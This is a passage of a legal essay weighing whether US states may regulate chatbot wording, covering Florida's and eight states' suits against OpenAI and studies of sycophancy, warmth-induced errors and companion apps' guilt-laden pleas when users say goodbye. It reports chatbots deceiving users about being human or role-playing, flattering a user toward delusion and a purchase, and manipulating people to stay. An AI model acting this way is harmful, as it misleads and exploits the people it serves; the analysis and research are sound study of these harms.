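*Jarlstrom v. Aldridge* helps a chatbot's operator only with titles that have no fixed meaning. Järlström was an engineer in the ordinary sense of the word, so Oregon had punished a true statement. An operator could cite the case to argue that "sleep coach" or "study counselor" doesn't imply a license. That argument doesn't work for "licensed psychologist", which has one meaning that no chatbot fits. In *American Academy of Pain Management v. Joseph* (2004), the Ninth Circuit upheld California's limits on doctors who advertise as "board certified", because state law had given that phrase a specific meaning. AB 489 is easy to defend when it covers "M.D." and "registered nurse". It is harder to defend if a board reads the word "implies" broadly, for example by deciding that a calm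 clinical tone suggests a human doctor.

### "I am human"

"I am human" is a factual claim, like the claim to hold a license, and it is always false when a chatbot makes it. Whether a reasonable user would believe it depends on the product. Few people would believe it from a bank's help window, but more might believe it from a companion app that shows a photograph, makes typing errors and takes a minute to reply. The *Complaint* (2026) that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI on June 1 cites an experiment in which people chatted with a human and a version of ChatGPT and more often picked ChatGPT as the human.

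The government can punish a lie most easily when it is used to sell something. In 2014 the FTC settled with JDI Dating, an English company whose dating sites sent new members flirtatious messages from computer-generated profiles. Members had to pay for an upgrade before they could answer. The company paid $616,165, and the FTC didn't need a special law on bots to bring the case. It would be almost the same case if Mia told a man that she was a real woman and he subscribed to keep talking to her.

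The case is harder if the app is free, because the operator could say that the user lost nothing, which would make Mia's claim more like Alvarez's boast. The state would answer that the user gave up personal data, which the company can make money from. California's 2018 bot law avoids this dispute because it requires an intent to influence a sale or a vote. Washington and Connecticut forbid companion chatbots from claiming to be human whether or not anyone pays. Their bans could probably survive Breyer's intermediate scrutiny, since a company has little legitimate interest in fooling its own customers. Under Kennedy's approach, the states would have to identify the harm more precisely.

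A notice prevents this deception only if the chatbot doesn't contradict it. Character.AI displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up, but Megan Garcia alleged that the characters denied this. Under ordinary advertising law, a disclaimer can explain a claim but can't correct one it contradicts. Judge Conway let Garcia's claim under Florida's deceptive practices law proceed, but the parties settled before she had to prove it.

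### "I missed you"

This sentence is much harder to treat as a statement of fact, because people rarely mean such phrases literally. A hotel that emails a former guest "We miss you!" isn't claiming that anyone is sad, and no regulator would ask it for proof. Read literally, the sentence is false of current chatbots under any theory of consciousness, because the model behind a typical companion app does nothing for a particular user between that user's messages and so has no time in which to miss them.

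Most users who know that Mia is software would probably take the line as a pleasantry or as part of her character. Others might believe that the program longs for them, and a notice that she is an AI wouldn't correct that. New York's clause on deceiving minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature" targets this belief.

Whether the chatbot is selling something matters most here. "I missed you" at the start of a conversation resembles the comforting lies that Breyer thought useful, but "I missed you so much, please unlock unlimited messages so we never have to stop" is a sales pitch. In January 2025, advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate the companion app Replika, alleging among other things that it promoted paid upgrades at emotionally or sexually charged moments. If the evidence showed that an operator had trained or instructed its chatbot to express longing at the paywall, a court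 could treat the longing as misleading commercial speech. Washington's ban on seeking purchases as a condition of keeping a relationship addresses a similar situation, so it is one of the easiest items on the state's list to defend. A general ban on "I missed you" would be difficult to justify under *Alvarez* as a rule about lies, because it would also cover users who pay nothing and are not fooled.

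### How Florida, other states and the FTC have proceeded

Florida has gone further, and without a chatbot statute. Its suit accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of violating the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges, among other deceptions, that OpenAI falsely represents ChatGPT as having human characteristics through "first-person pronouns, emotive language, and other anthropomorphic features". The state argues that ChatGPT's manner leads users to believe they are talking to a "you" and never an "it", and that they therefore share more information and buy more expensive subscriptions. It seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation and a court order to stop the practices.

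If Florida won on this point, a judge could impose something like the pronoun ban that New York's legislators gave up, but the state will probably have trouble winning. Under the test Florida quotes, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances" to the consumer's detriment. ChatGPT is widely known to be an AI, and a reasonable adult who reads "I found three options" does not conclude that a person wrote it. Florida's lawyers seem to anticipate this objection, and add that users who know they are talking to a machine may still take it for an "aware artificial intelligence". That belief is more plausible, but the pronoun "I" is weak evidence for it, since a chatbot can say "I have no feelings."

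The state's best example is Allan Brooks, whose case has little to do with pronouns. Brooks, who had not finished high school, spent weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. It told him that he was close to a historic discovery and that it was nearing sentience. It also said he would need a paid subscription to develop his theory, and he bought one immediately. When he asked whether this was real, it answered "No, I'm not role-playing." A former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the logs found that ChatGPT had flattered Brooks in 91% of its messages. Florida can point to a false statement, a user who checked before relying on it, and a purchase. It would still have to address the fact that nobody at OpenAI wrote or approved the sentences, though that matters less in a deceptive practices claim than in a fraud case.

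Florida also alleges that claiming emotions is an unfair practice. Under that theory, the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was deceived, but it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. If a court used the theory to penalize warmth in general, it would be restricting speech without the justification that the speech was false.

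Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, predicted that Florida's suit would serve as a playbook for other plaintiffs even if it failed. Six weeks later, eight states (Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed coordinated suits against OpenAI. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to build trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused ChatGPT of doing all this while acting as users' "fake friend". OpenAI answered that it has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders.

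The eight states' theory is easier to defend than Florida's claim about pronouns because the states treat the friendly manner as the reason people believed harmful advice, so a court wouldn't have to find that friendliness is itself a lie. The states could also win on other grounds, such as OpenAI's assurances that ChatGPT is safe. Those assurances are a company's ordinary commercial speech about its product, and a ruling on them would have little bearing on how a chatbot may talk. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that the suits followed Meta's agreement to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. A similar settlement with OpenAI could change ChatGPT's style without a ruling.

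The FTC began in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they design companion characters, make money from engagement, and inform users and parents about risks. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. As of early December 2026, it was not known to have brought a case over a chatbot's claimed feelings.

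### The defense that role-play is fiction

An operator's best answer to a charge of deception is often that the user asked for a story. A novelist who writes "I was born in Kansas" in a character's voice isn't lying, and neither is an actor who reads the line aloud. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court protected a crude parody of an interview with the minister Jerry Falwell, partly because no reasonable reader would take it as fact. An adult who asks Mia to play a nurse in wartime London and then reads "I'm as real as you are, darling" has received the fiction she asked for. Any subscription fee pays for the entertainment, and her request serves the same purpose as a notice that the character is fictional.

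The defense that a persona is fictional is strongest when the user sets up the fiction and weaker when the operator does. Somebody who downloads an app advertised as "interactive stories" knows the persona is fictional. But if the operator advertises the app only with "Meet someone who understands you", the user hasn't agreed to fiction, and the operator can't wait until he complains to call the persona fictional.

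Fiction also stops being a defense when the user tries to leave the story. Brooks asked ChatGPT directly whether it was role-playing, and it said no. A person who asks that question wants a true answer, and a rule requiring one would restrict very little fiction. But a model can't always tell a sincere question from a line of dialogue. "Are you real?" might come from a frightened teenager or from a character in a ghost story. A legislature could give users a fixed way to ask, such as a button outside the dialogue, and penalize only false answers to questions asked that way.

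Real-world consequences limit the defense as well. If a character in a story begs for money to pay her rent, a user who gives it is charged real money. Similarly, a surgeon in a hospital drama can give orders without deceiving anybody, but a depressed user who asks a "therapist" character whether to stop taking his medication may follow the answer. The amended New York bill handles this difference fairly well because its test is whether the conduct would be illegal for a human, and an actor who plays a doctor commits no crime. California's AB 489 has no express exception for fiction, but it refers to care and advice "being offered", which a court could read to exclude a doctor in a story.

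Governor Hochul raised a similar concern in November 2026 when she vetoed another bill, which would have required generative AI systems to warn users that their output might be inaccurate. She objected that the bill would have applied to artistic and expressive content that isn't meant to be factual, and might therefore face constitutional challenges, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had lobbied her on the bill. A few weeks earlier, she had signed the law on chatbots and minors, which has no general exception for fiction.

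## Does it matter that a rule targets product design or protects children?

A state doesn't have to show that a chatbot deceived anyone if it can persuade a court to relax the usual tests. It might argue that its rule governs how a company builds a product and affects speech only incidentally. It might also argue that government has more power over what companies say to children. New York could make both arguments for S9051, which describes its prohibitions as limits on "design features" and is meant to protect minors.

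A state can require a companion app to encrypt its users' messages or fix a payment button that charges people twice, and these design rules are clearly not censorship. Several states now want courts to treat rules on personalized recommendations the same way. The dispute is over how much of a conversation a legislature can describe as a product feature.

### California's personalized feeds

California's SB 976, a 2024 law, bars social media companies from showing minors "addictive feeds" without a parent's verifiable consent. An addictive feed picks or ranks other users' posts based on information about the viewer, such as what she watched last week. Companies may still show minors posts from accounts they have asked to see.

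The trade association NetChoice challenged the law and mostly lost. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), the Ninth Circuit placed feeds on a spectrum, from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences back to them. Each company therefore had to bring evidence about its own feed. NetChoice won on one provision, which required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The court considered that rule content-based because it depended on what the screen displayed.

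Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on August 5 by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Edward Davila found that they were unlikely to show that their feeds were expressive. The companies had argued that a feed conveys a message close to "we think you will find this interesting". Davila answered that nobody at the companies decides what is interesting. He reasoned that software predicts from a viewer's history whether she will like a video, comment on it or watch it to the end, so the resulting feed is "merely a mirror" and doesn't reflect what the companies' executives think of the videos.

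The companies also pointed to the engineers who build these systems and choose goals such as keeping users engaged. Davila did not think choosing such a goal was expressive either. He contrasted it with writing content moderation standards, which SB 976 does not change. People who write standards against hate speech or self-harm, he reasoned, make moral judgments about what belongs on the platform.

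EPIC (2026), a privacy group that filed a brief supporting California, welcomed the ruling and described engagement features as a "content-agnostic" choice. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, called the ruling a blow to the platforms' rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content they enjoy. Davila's finding is preliminary, and the companies have appealed. He declined to block the law in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

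### Is a companion chatbot a mirror too?

Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, thinks the ruling gives other states a template for regulating feeds. A state might try to extend that template to chatbots. If a developer trained the model behind Mia, the companion persona, to keep people talking, Mia may write "I missed you" for much the same reason that a feed shows cat videos, and the words would not express any executive's feelings about the user.

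Feeds are a poor comparison for AI speech because a feed arranges posts that other people wrote. Under SB 976, a teenager can still search for any video on YouTube, but a ban on "I missed you" stops a chatbot from saying it.

Davila's reasoning also contains an argument against style rules. California's side had described editorial judgment as filling in a blank, which a platform does when it bans nudity but not when it shows whatever its software predicts. An operator that instructs its model to be "warm and a little shy" has also filled in the blank, and New York's ban on flattery limits what every operator may put there.

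New York's twelve-hour limit on memory resembles SB 976 more closely because it restricts the use of a user's information, and an investigator could check compliance in the operator's database without judging what the chatbot says. But Mia's operator would have a better defense than TikTok did. The platforms relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that kept drug companies from using doctors' prescribing records in their marketing. Davila agreed that information about an audience can make a message more compelling, but he found no message in the feeds. If a chatbot's output is speech at all, "How did the exam go?" is a message, and the operator can't send it without stored information about the exam.

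### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota has made the design argument about a system that generates new content. Its law, in force from August 1, 2026, forbids companies from letting users create realistic images that add an intimate body part to a picture of an identifiable person. A company can owe $500,000 for each "access, download, or use", according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool generates and edits images, sued over the law in late July.

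The Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that the law regulates conduct, namely "whether a technical tool can have a certain feature". The state noted that xAI itself had called Grok Imagine a tool, treated image editing as a feature it could switch off, and referred to the results as images "that users create". The state compared the feature to software that breaks copy protection and to computer code for printing guns, which appeals courts have treated as functional. It also cited the *Garcia* ruling to argue that a chatbot app can be a product.

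xAI conceded that Minnesota has a compelling interest in stopping people from making and spreading nude images of others without consent. Its objection, quoted by MPR News (2026), was that the law also punishes "a substantial amount of protected speech". The complaint included satirical pictures of Donald Trump and Elon Musk in very little clothing. Techdirt, which has little sympathy for Musk, noted that the law could cover somebody who edits a photo of himself. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an earlier version but turned against the final one.

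So far neither side has won on the design argument. On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue, and he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Appeals courts normally consider a challenger's chances before granting such an order, so the judges may have seen some merit in xAI's case, but nobody outside the court knows which part persuaded them. No later ruling was known as of early December.

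Even if Minnesota wins, much of its argument would not apply to a style rule. The state says that xAI cannot assert its users' rights because it forbids them to make fake nudes and has sued some who did. Mia's operator wants to give its users the affection they came for, so their interests match. Minnesota also argues that Grok Imagine expresses nothing apart from its users' prompts, whereas Mia's operator gave her a personality before any user arrived. Finally, fake nudes injure people who never used the tool, while flattery affects only the person who reads it.

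### What *Chiles* says about labels

Colorado defended its ban on conversion therapy for minors as a regulation of "treatment", and the lower courts upheld it under the rational-basis test. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Chiles v. Salazar*, where Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, "The First Amendment is no word game." A court has to ask what the law does in the case before it, whatever the state calls the law.

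The same Colorado law could regulate conduct in one case and speech in another. Chiles objected only to the limits on talk, not to the state's power to ban physical methods such as electric shocks. "Design feature" in S9051 likewise covers both a stored record and a compliment, and a court following *Chiles* would consider them separately.

Gorsuch allowed for laws that burden speech incidentally, but only in narrow circumstances. Either the speech must be closely tied to separate unlawful conduct, or the state must be restricting expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. A ban on flattery meets neither condition, since complimenting a teenager is lawful and the state objects to what the compliment says. Washington's rule against asking minors for purchases as a condition of a relationship fits better, because a state can regulate unfair sales tactics.

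A state will answer that *Chiles* concerned viewpoint discrimination, while New York's rules don't favor a side in any public debate. That distinction is real, but it is harder to apply to flattery, because New York's law lets a chatbot tell a student that her essay is terrible but not effusively call it brilliant. An operator could compare this to the ban on insulting trademarks in *Matal v. Tam*. The state would have to persuade the court that "flattery" means only undeserved praise.

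In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned that the decision might make speech-only treatments "effectively unregulatable", according to CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban*. The majority did not go that far, and it distinguished malpractice suits, which require proof that a professional breached a duty and injured somebody. By that reasoning, a family that can prove a chatbot harmed their son has a stronger legal basis for a lawsuit than a state has for banning a tone of voice outright.

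### Can a rule about wording be a design rule?

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), the enacted text, names eleven unsafe features and lets the attorney general add others. All of the eleven except the memory limit depend on the content of the chatbot's outputs. An investigator would have to read the conversation to prove a violation involving any of those ten.

Under *City of Austin*, the need to read a message to apply the rules would not by itself make them content-based. But an official who reads a message to decide whether it is too affectionate is judging the quality the state wants to suppress. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* is another obstacle to defending the rules as regulation of product design. California was regulating a packaged product, video games, and the Court still treated the law as a restriction on speech because it applied to games according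 to what they depicted.

Two rulings from 2025 show roughly where courts may draw the line between content-based and content-neutral design rules. The Ninth Circuit treated the rule on "like" counts as content-based. The Eleventh Circuit let Florida enforce a law that keeps younger children off platforms defined partly by features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications. The court thought the law was probably content-neutral because those features work the same way whatever the posts say.

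Chatbots have features of this kind too. A state could limit late-night notifications, rewards for daily logins, or session length. It could also forbid developers from rewarding a model during training for the amount of time minors spend with it. Investigators would look for violations in the company's training records and would not have to judge whether a phrase like "Great question!" is flattery. Such a rule would target the decision to pursue engagement, which Davila considered unexpressive. A developer might still challenge the rule because it would change what chatbots say, but the state could justify it without objecting to any particular sentence.

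A court that reads S9051 closely will therefore probably treat most of it as regulating speech. The state would then have to rely on the age of the audience.

### What states may keep from children

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court held that a state may treat sexual material as obscene for minors even when it is not obscene for adults. The Court upheld the conviction of Sam Ginsberg, who ran a lunch counter on Long Island and had sold a sixteen-year-old boy "girlie" magazines that adults had a right to buy. New York needed only a rational basis for thinking the magazines harmful to minors. The Court also noted that parents who disagreed could buy the magazines for their children.

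In *Brown*, California asked for the same freedom to restrict children's access to violent video games, and the Court refused by seven votes to two. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that a state's power to protect children does not include "a free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed." Governments have long limited children's access to sexual material, he explained, but there was no similar tradition for violence, which is common in children's books such as *Grimms' Fairy Tales*.

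There is no tradition of keeping praise or sympathy from children either. New York can rely on *Ginsberg* for its clause on sexually explicit material, but the fit is imperfect because courts now apply *Ginsberg* only to material that lacks serious value for minors, and the clause has no exception for material with such value. *Ginsberg* doesn't support the rules on flattery, opinions and emotion. Colorado's conversion therapy law also protected only minors, and the state linked the therapy to depression and suicide attempts, but the law was still subject to strict scrutiny in *Chiles*.

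The state could try to distinguish *Brown* by arguing that it concerned ideas, whereas S9051 concerns a simulated relationship. Unlike a game, a chatbot can remember that a boy's parents are divorcing. Scalia answered part of this argument in *Brown*. When California argued that games were special because they were interactive, he replied that good literature is interactive too, since it draws readers into the story and makes them judge the characters.

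Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that California's law was invalid, but on the ground that it was vague. He warned against assuming that a new medium affects children in the same way as a book, and a state defending a chatbot law will quote him often. Of the four justices who joined Scalia's opinion, only Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan took part in *Chiles*, so *Brown* may be less secure than its lopsided vote suggests. It still binds every lower court, and under it a state would need strong proof that the particular wording it forbids harms minors.

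New York's case is also weaker because S9051 has no provision for parental consent, whereas SB 976 lets a parent consent to a personalized feed. Under S9051, a mother who wants her autistic son to practice small talk with a friendly chatbot cannot permit it to say that it enjoyed the conversation. The state would find it hard to describe a rule that overrides her as support for parental authority, which was one of the Court's reasons for upholding the law in *Ginsberg*.

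### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

A rule for minors affects adults if companies have to find out who is a minor. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state's power under *Ginsberg* to keep this material from children includes the power to require proof of age, as shops do for alcohol. In his view, adults have a right to see the material but no right to see it without proving their age, so the law burdens their speech only incidentally. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law satisfied. Kagan argued in dissent that strict scrutiny should apply to a law that burdens adults' access to protected speech because of its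 content, although she thought Texas might be able to meet it.

Thomas's first step, that Texas was protecting minors from speech they had no right to receive, is the difficult one for a style rule. "I'm sorry you had a bad day" is not obscene for anyone, so an operator would argue that *Paxton* does not apply. The state would answer that the decision also describes age checks in general as ordinary and increasingly practical. But an age check enforces a restriction, so if New York may not keep chatbots from sympathizing with sixteen-year-olds, it has no reason to make adults prove their age.

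The Supreme Court has not yet said how far *Paxton* extends. In August 2025 it declined to block a Mississippi law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media accounts. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that result because NetChoice had not shown enough immediate harm, but he wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

### New York's unverified adults

S9051 makes it unlawful for an operator to provide the forbidden features to a "covered user" (any user in New York) unless it meets two conditions. The user must not be a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows is under eighteen, and the operator must have used an approved method to determine that he isn't one. Because both conditions are required, an operator must treat every user as a minor until it has checked his age.

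Suppose a 52-year-old widower in Buffalo pays to talk to Mia and has never proved his age. From January 1, 2027, New York's rule bars Mia from telling him she is sorry about his wife's death, giving him her opinion of his cooking or recalling what he said last week about his health. He cannot lift these restrictions by typing his date of birth, because an operator may rely on a user's own statement of age only if the user says he is a minor. The rule does not apply if he drives to New Jersey and opens the app there.

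The statute makes the check less intrusive than it could have been. An operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. Ordinarily the operator must delete the information immediately after the attempt and may not use it for anything else.

The state can argue that this burden is lighter than the one in *Paxton*. An adult who refuses the check in Texas cannot enter the website, whereas the widower can still use Mia for recipes and tax questions. The check also happens before the conversation and need not reveal anything about it. A rule that relied on self-reported age would do little, since a thirteen-year-old can enter a false birthday.

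The widower has a good answer in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), where the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling the general public books that might corrupt the young. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that this was "to burn the house to roast the pig." New York lets adults opt out, which Michigan did not, but the two laws are similar in that everyone gets the children's version by default. *Lamont* also supports him. The addressee there could receive a Chinese magazine by returning a card, and the Court thought even that step would deter people. People who talk to a chatbot about grief or drinking may be just as reluctant to attach proof of identity to their accounts, even if the law requires the company to delete it.

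Age checks also make mistakes. If a million adults in New York let software estimate their age from a photograph, and it misclassifies 2% of them as minors, 20,000 adults will have to prove their age another way or accept the restricted version. A company might find this too much trouble and give every user the restricted version. The penalties would have encouraged that decision, even though the state could say it was the company's own choice.

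A pending lawsuit may give an early indication. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids' online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reported in late November that NetChoice had challenged New York's SAFE for Kids Act under the First Amendment. That 2024 law restricts personalized feeds for minors much as SB 976 does, and S9051 borrows the Act's methods for checking age. No ruling was known as of early December. If a court blocked those methods, S9051's own requirements for a "reasonable" check would still apply, but an operator could use the court's reasoning to challenge them.

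The court could also uphold the SAFE for Kids Act on grounds that do little to support S9051. It might accept, as Davila did, that a personalized feed expresses nothing. An adult who refuses an age check would then lose only a way of sorting other people's posts, whereas under S9051 the widower in Buffalo would lose the words themselves.

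## What does the evidence show about chatbot wording and harm?

Whether a state may bar a chatbot from using those words with the widower, or with a fifteen-year-old, depends partly on how they affect people. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban on accountants soliciting clients in person. It held that even when a state restricts commercial speech, it must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will materially reduce it.

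In *Brown*, the video game case, California could not show that violent games cause harm to children. Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, explains that nearly all of the research showed correlation rather than causation. Scalia also doubted the studies measured anything serious. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The researcher California relied on most admitted that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects as the games.

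Some research on chatbots has the same weakness. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes a survey that followed more than 2,000 people for a year and linked heavier chatbot use with greater loneliness. That link could exist because chatbots isolate people or because lonely people turn to chatbots. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) sorts twenty-one concerns about human-like AI into five categories, but a court would want evidence of which ones actually happen and whether the chatbot's wording causes them. Randomized experiments can help answer those questions, and researchers have run several on the features that the new laws target.

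### The pronoun "I"

No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have changed only whether a chatbot says "I" and measured whether people trusted it more. The closest test is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). In it, 804 adults imagined being in a quarrel and read an AI's verdict on it, written either in a neutral, machine-like style or in the style of a close friend. The friendly style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to apologize.

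A preprint of the article, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reports that the friendly style modestly raised readers' "moral trust" in the AI, which includes the belief that it is truthful and has integrity. The increase was 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 7, and it was smaller when the verdict also took the reader's side. But the researchers changed the greeting, warmth and informality together, so nobody can tell how much the word "I" contributed.

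People seem to read some first-person phrases as signs of a mind. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), participants rewrote AI outputs to make them less human-like, and picked out "I think" and "I remember" because they made the system seem "like it has a brain or is conscious". A state could cite this to show that the wording conveys something false, but it would still have to show that the impression leads people to trust the chatbot too much.

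Other evidence suggests that making a chatbot seem more human can lower trust. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment with about 470 people. Those who watched a video presenting language models as companions trusted the models' output less than those who watched one presenting them as tools (an average of 4.31 against 4.77). In *CompanionSim* (2026), whose participants rated synthetic conversations, a chatbot's claims about relationships also lowered trust. Neither study tested pronouns, but a state can't assume that making a chatbot sound more human always makes people trust it more.

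### Warmth and wrong answers

Training a model to sound sympathetic can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the AI's replies in real conversations, keeping the same content but adding empathy, informality, validation and inclusive pronouns such as "we". They retrained five models on the rewritten conversations, then asked the models questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

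The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.43 percentage points on average. On medical questions the gap was 8.6 points. The gap widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad. In the researchers' example, a sad user says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model responds with sympathy and confirms his belief.

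Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models to be cold, meaning concise and emotionally neutral. Those versions did about as well as the originals or better, so retraining by itself doesn't explain the errors. A system prompt telling a model to be warm had a weaker and less consistent effect than training. The five models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

These findings support a rule about training more strongly than a rule about wording. If a state made the operator delete "I'm so sorry" from the reply about the flat Earth, the user would still read that he was right. An operator would argue that the state should require accuracy and not regulate tone. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, though they say it is an open question whether that would preserve both warmth and honesty. The study tested models,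 not people, so it doesn't show how many users would believe the errors.

### Flattery and users' judgment

The evidence against sycophancy is stronger because it comes from people. Cheng and colleagues first compared 11 AI models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

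The researchers then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. People whose AI endorsed their behavior rated themselves more in the right than people whose AI criticized it, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. But they trusted the AI more and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings has a reason to keep the flattery.

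An operator would point out the experiment's limits. It measured what people said they would do after a single conversation, and it had no neutral version. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers told the critical AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from harsh criticism instead of flattery.

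A larger difficulty for New York is that the study measured endorsement of a person's conduct, not compliments. It supports the ban on "sycophancy" but provides no evidence about compliments like "Great question!" A neutral tone did not reduce the effect, so a law that only toned down the language would probably not help. The harm came from what the AI told people about their quarrels. A rule aimed at that would require an official to decide when a user should be told he was wrong, which is much harder to defend under the First Amendment than a rule about tone.

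An older experiment found the opposite effect on trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 47 participants relied on a standard version of ChatGPT throughout a three-part task, but only 29 relied on a sycophantic version throughout. Perhaps people notice empty agreement more easily in a task than in a quarrel where they want to be right.

### Pleas when a user says goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user, chatting briefly with six popular apps and then saying goodbye, 1,200 times in all. Five apps replied with guilt, teasing hints or other pressure in 37% of cases on average, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, which suggests that a company can offer a companion without such replies.

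An experiment with 1,161 US adults then tested whether the pressure works. Each person talked for fifteen minutes with a chatbot called Jessie before sending a prewritten goodbye. Jessie gave one of six randomly chosen replies, and the person could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Effect on time, in standard deviations |
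|---|---|---|---|
| "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | 16 | 0.2 | (comparison) |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 0.38 |
| "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 43 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| "\*Grabs you by the arm before you can leave\* 'No, you're not going.'" | 63 | 1.6 | 0.52 |
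| "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 | 3.6 | 1.02 |

A ban on the pronoun "I" would have prohibited the polite goodbye but allowed two of the replies that kept people in the chat longer.

Washington's rule against acting distressed or abandoned fits the evidence better, but it most clearly covers "I need you", the least effective reply. The most effective reply expresses no distress, so the state would have to rely on its separate rule against discouraging breaks. People stayed mainly out of curiosity, or wrote back because they were angry, which is not how legislators seem to assume the replies work. Guilt had no measurable effect, although De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt may need a longer relationship than one conversation.

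An extra minute with a chatbot is a small harm, and the participants were paid adults who had only just met Jessie. Still, this is good evidence for a narrow rule, because the replies interfered with a decision that people had already made. In a review of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. They were not staying for enjoyment, so it is hard to argue that the pleas gave them something they valued.

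### Voice, persona and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial that tested whether a more expressive chatbot makes people lonelier. The team, which included researchers from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. The engaging voice had instructions that made it more emotional in both intonation and content.

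After adjusting for time spent, people who used either the engaging or the neutral voice ended up slightly less lonely than people who used text, and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The effects on loneliness were tiny (coefficients of −0.03 for the engaging voice and −0.04 for the neutral one). They faded among people who talked for longer. At high levels of use, the neutral voice, not the engaging one that a legislator might expect to do harm, went with more problematic use and less socializing than text.

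However, adjusting for time may hide any harm an engaging voice does by getting people to talk longer. People talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text, and those who talked longest were the loneliest and most dependent at the end. But participants chose how long to talk, so that last finding is a correlation of the sort the Court found insufficient in *Brown*. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none.

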